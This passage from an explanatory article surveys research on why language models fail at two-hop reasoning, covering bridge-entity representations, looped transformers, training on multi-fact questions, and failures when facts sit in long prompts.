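The model had learned all the facts, but it could use a fact as the second step only if it had been trained on two-hop questions that used that fact. Whether those questions also used the first fact mattered much less.

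To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way in different contexts. By layer 5, the bridge entity was clearly readable from the vector at the first relation's token. They replaced that vector with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. In the Lennon example, this would mean taking the vector for John Lennon from a question about Liverpool's most famous singer and using it in the question about Imagine. If the two vectors are interchangeable, the answer should still be Yoko Ono.

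Early in training, this replacement usually broke the answer. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time accuracy on the II test rose, and those from the other facts began to work later, as accuracy on the OI test rose. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the information there. The model therefore seems to need a consistent representation of the bridge entity before it can combine facts in new ways.

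A consistent representation wasn't enough for the IO and OO tests. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to turn a finished answer into an output. They tested this by trying to predict the vector at the final layer, $h^L$, from the vector at an earlier layer $\ell$ with one matrix:

$$h^{L}\approx W h^{\ell}$$

For single facts, this worked almost perfectly from layer 5 on, as expected if the model has already found the answer by then. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

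Blocking attention gave the same result. The model hardly needed to attend to the entity in layers 6 to 8 to recall single facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to almost zero when the researchers blocked attention from the second relation to the bridge entity in those layers. The lower layers had learned to look up the facts, but the upper layers had learned to look up only those that had served as the second step in training.

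This gives a reason why models can fail to combine two facts when they resolve the bridge entity late. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored only in the lower layers, the upper layers can't retrieve it, even when they receive a good representation of Lennon.

### Reusing layers

If this diagnosis is right, training the upper layers on the missing facts should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the correct second entity from the vectors for an entity and a relation. This substantially improved accuracy on the IO and OO tests, although the training included no new two-hop questions.

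They also tried a *looped* transformer, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four. The output of the first pass through these weights becomes the input to the second, so any fact the model learns is available at both stages. This model scored 97% on the IO test, 84% on OO and 97% on OI. An appendix gives lower scores for a looped model, about 60% on OO and 80% on OI, but even these are far better than the standard model's OO results.

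The loop also made the bridge entity's vector more like that of an ordinary input. The similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector at layer 1 was 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard model. The upper layers could then process an inferred bridge entity much like one named in the text.

The looped and standard models both perform eight steps, so extra depth can't explain the improvement. But depth still helps once the layers can share facts, since a four-layer looped model reached only about 10% on the OO test.

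Looping also helped with facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language. Accuracy was 74% to 79% on the IO test and 62% to 66% on the OO test, depending on the network's design. But Zhang and colleagues trained these models for the task and did not show that looping closes the gap in a general-purpose language model.

### Does this apply to ordinary language models?

A sharp division between practised and unpractised facts is artificial. Ordinary text mentions some facts in many contexts and others rarely, so a language model probably practises using some facts as a second step far more than others. This could help explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well when the bridge entity was a country, since texts often discuss a country's capital, language or leader without first introducing the country.

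In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the models should succeed mainly when the known fact comes second.

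Practice at combining facts also helps existing models. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correct answers to questions about dates, such as which of several events happened first. The table shows how often the model still failed when it knew all the dates and could answer each part separately.

| Number of facts in training questions | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
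|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The model's knowledge of individual dates barely changed, so the improvement came from using that knowledge better. The last two rows also involved longer training with more adjustable weights, which accounts for some of the difference from the second row. Training on questions of one length did little to improve performance on longer ones. Similarly, transformers that learned to track permutations failed on sequences longer than those in their training.

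This is only indirect evidence about bridge entities. A model can recall all the dates independently and then compare them, but it has to identify John Lennon before it can look for his spouse. The prompt also let the model write up to four sentences of reasoning, so these failures did not all occur within a single pass.

### When both facts are in the text

A model can fail to connect facts even when they are in the text and it doesn't need to recall them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The models included standard transformers and several kinds of *linear models*, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

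The two-hop test was only seven sentences long. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for the birth year of one of the people in the second group. Guessing at random among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The eight-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and all the other models trained on one trillion tokens stayed within five percentage points of chance. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the larger transformers lost most of their advantage.

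In a simpler test with five people, the transformers found a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, even with 500 tokens of unrelated text. The difficult part was therefore following the link between two people. A lack of depth probably doesn't explain this difficulty, because the largest models have 32 layers and the task needs only two lookups. A model could even copy the year to the linking sentence before it reaches the question.

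Allen-Zhu attributes the failure mainly to the training data and recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training. In separate experiments with synthetic training data, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow several links in a text. Transformers can therefore learn the skill, but the models did not learn it reliably from these web texts. They were trained only to predict text, so the results don't describe finished chatbots. Detkov and colleagues report perfect two-hop scores for facts in a prompt, which shows that some released models don't have this weakness, at least for clearly stated chains.

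Models still struggled with a less familiar format. Detkov and colleagues described a network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of connections and asked for a node exactly two steps from a starting node. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly named a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9% to 40%. This task is harder than following two facts because the model also has to rule out the starting node's direct neighbours. The connections also have no labels, such as "spouse" or "performer", to show which one to follow.

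### Failing to find a fact or failing to combine it

A model may also give a wrong answer because it overlooks one of the facts in a long text. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to distinguish this from a failure to combine the facts. They gave models with 7 to 14 billion parameters a question and 18 documents, only two of which were needed for the answer. In some runs, the prompt also identified those two. If this improved a model's answers, the model had probably failed to recognise the relevant documents on its own.

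On questions based on Wikipedia, this hint raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 percentage points when both documents were in the last third of the text. The position of the documents mattered more than the distance between them. Ministral-8B was right 29.7% of the time when both documents were in the first third and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in the first third and one in the middle, it was right 21.5% of the time, closer to the lower figure. The researchers call this the *weakest link effect*, because missing one of the two facts is enough to make the model fail.

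They conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck, but their results don't rule out other causes. The hint also narrows the search from 18 documents to two, which may make the facts easier to combine. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 40.5% of the time when it received just the two relevant documents, compared with an average of 23.3% with all 18. Removing the irrelevant documents clearly helped, but most answers were still wrong. Some of those errors reflect strict scoring, which rejects correct answers that are worded slightly differently. A more lenient score would raise accuracy by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points.

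### What changes when a model writes the bridge entity down

Writing "John Lennon" before answering can help with all of these problems, but for different reasons.

| Cause of failure | What the model lacks | What writing the bridge entity changes |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity appears too late | Depth, in the form of suitable layers that remain | The second lookup starts from the first layer |
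| Only the lower layers can look up the second fact | Training at using the fact as a second step | The model can look up the fact as it would for a single question |
| The model doesn't follow a link in the text | Training at following links | The second step becomes an ordinary search for a name |
| The model overlooks a relevant passage | Attention to the right part of the text | Attention heads can search for the bridge entity's name |

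Most of these failures can occur even when the model represents the bridge entity correctly. Back-patching often works because the vector already contains useful information, and in the IO test the model fails even though it represents the bridge entity consistently. Zhang and colleagues' model did have a representation problem early in training, when vectors for the same entity were not interchangeable. Writing the entity's name should help in that case too, because it gives the model the same starting vector each time.

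Written reasoning reduces failures in practice, although these studies don't isolate the effect of writing a bridge entity. Zhang, Meng and Collier found that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did at least as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed. It wrote about six times as much on one of the two sets of questions. The extra text may have helped it find the facts as well as combine them.

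In Yu and colleagues' questions about dates, thinking mode corrected 23 of 32 failures by Qwen3-8B. The model could already write a few sentences without thinking mode, so the comparison is between brief and extended reasoning. Even with extended reasoning, it failed 53% of the questions that asked which events came before or after another.
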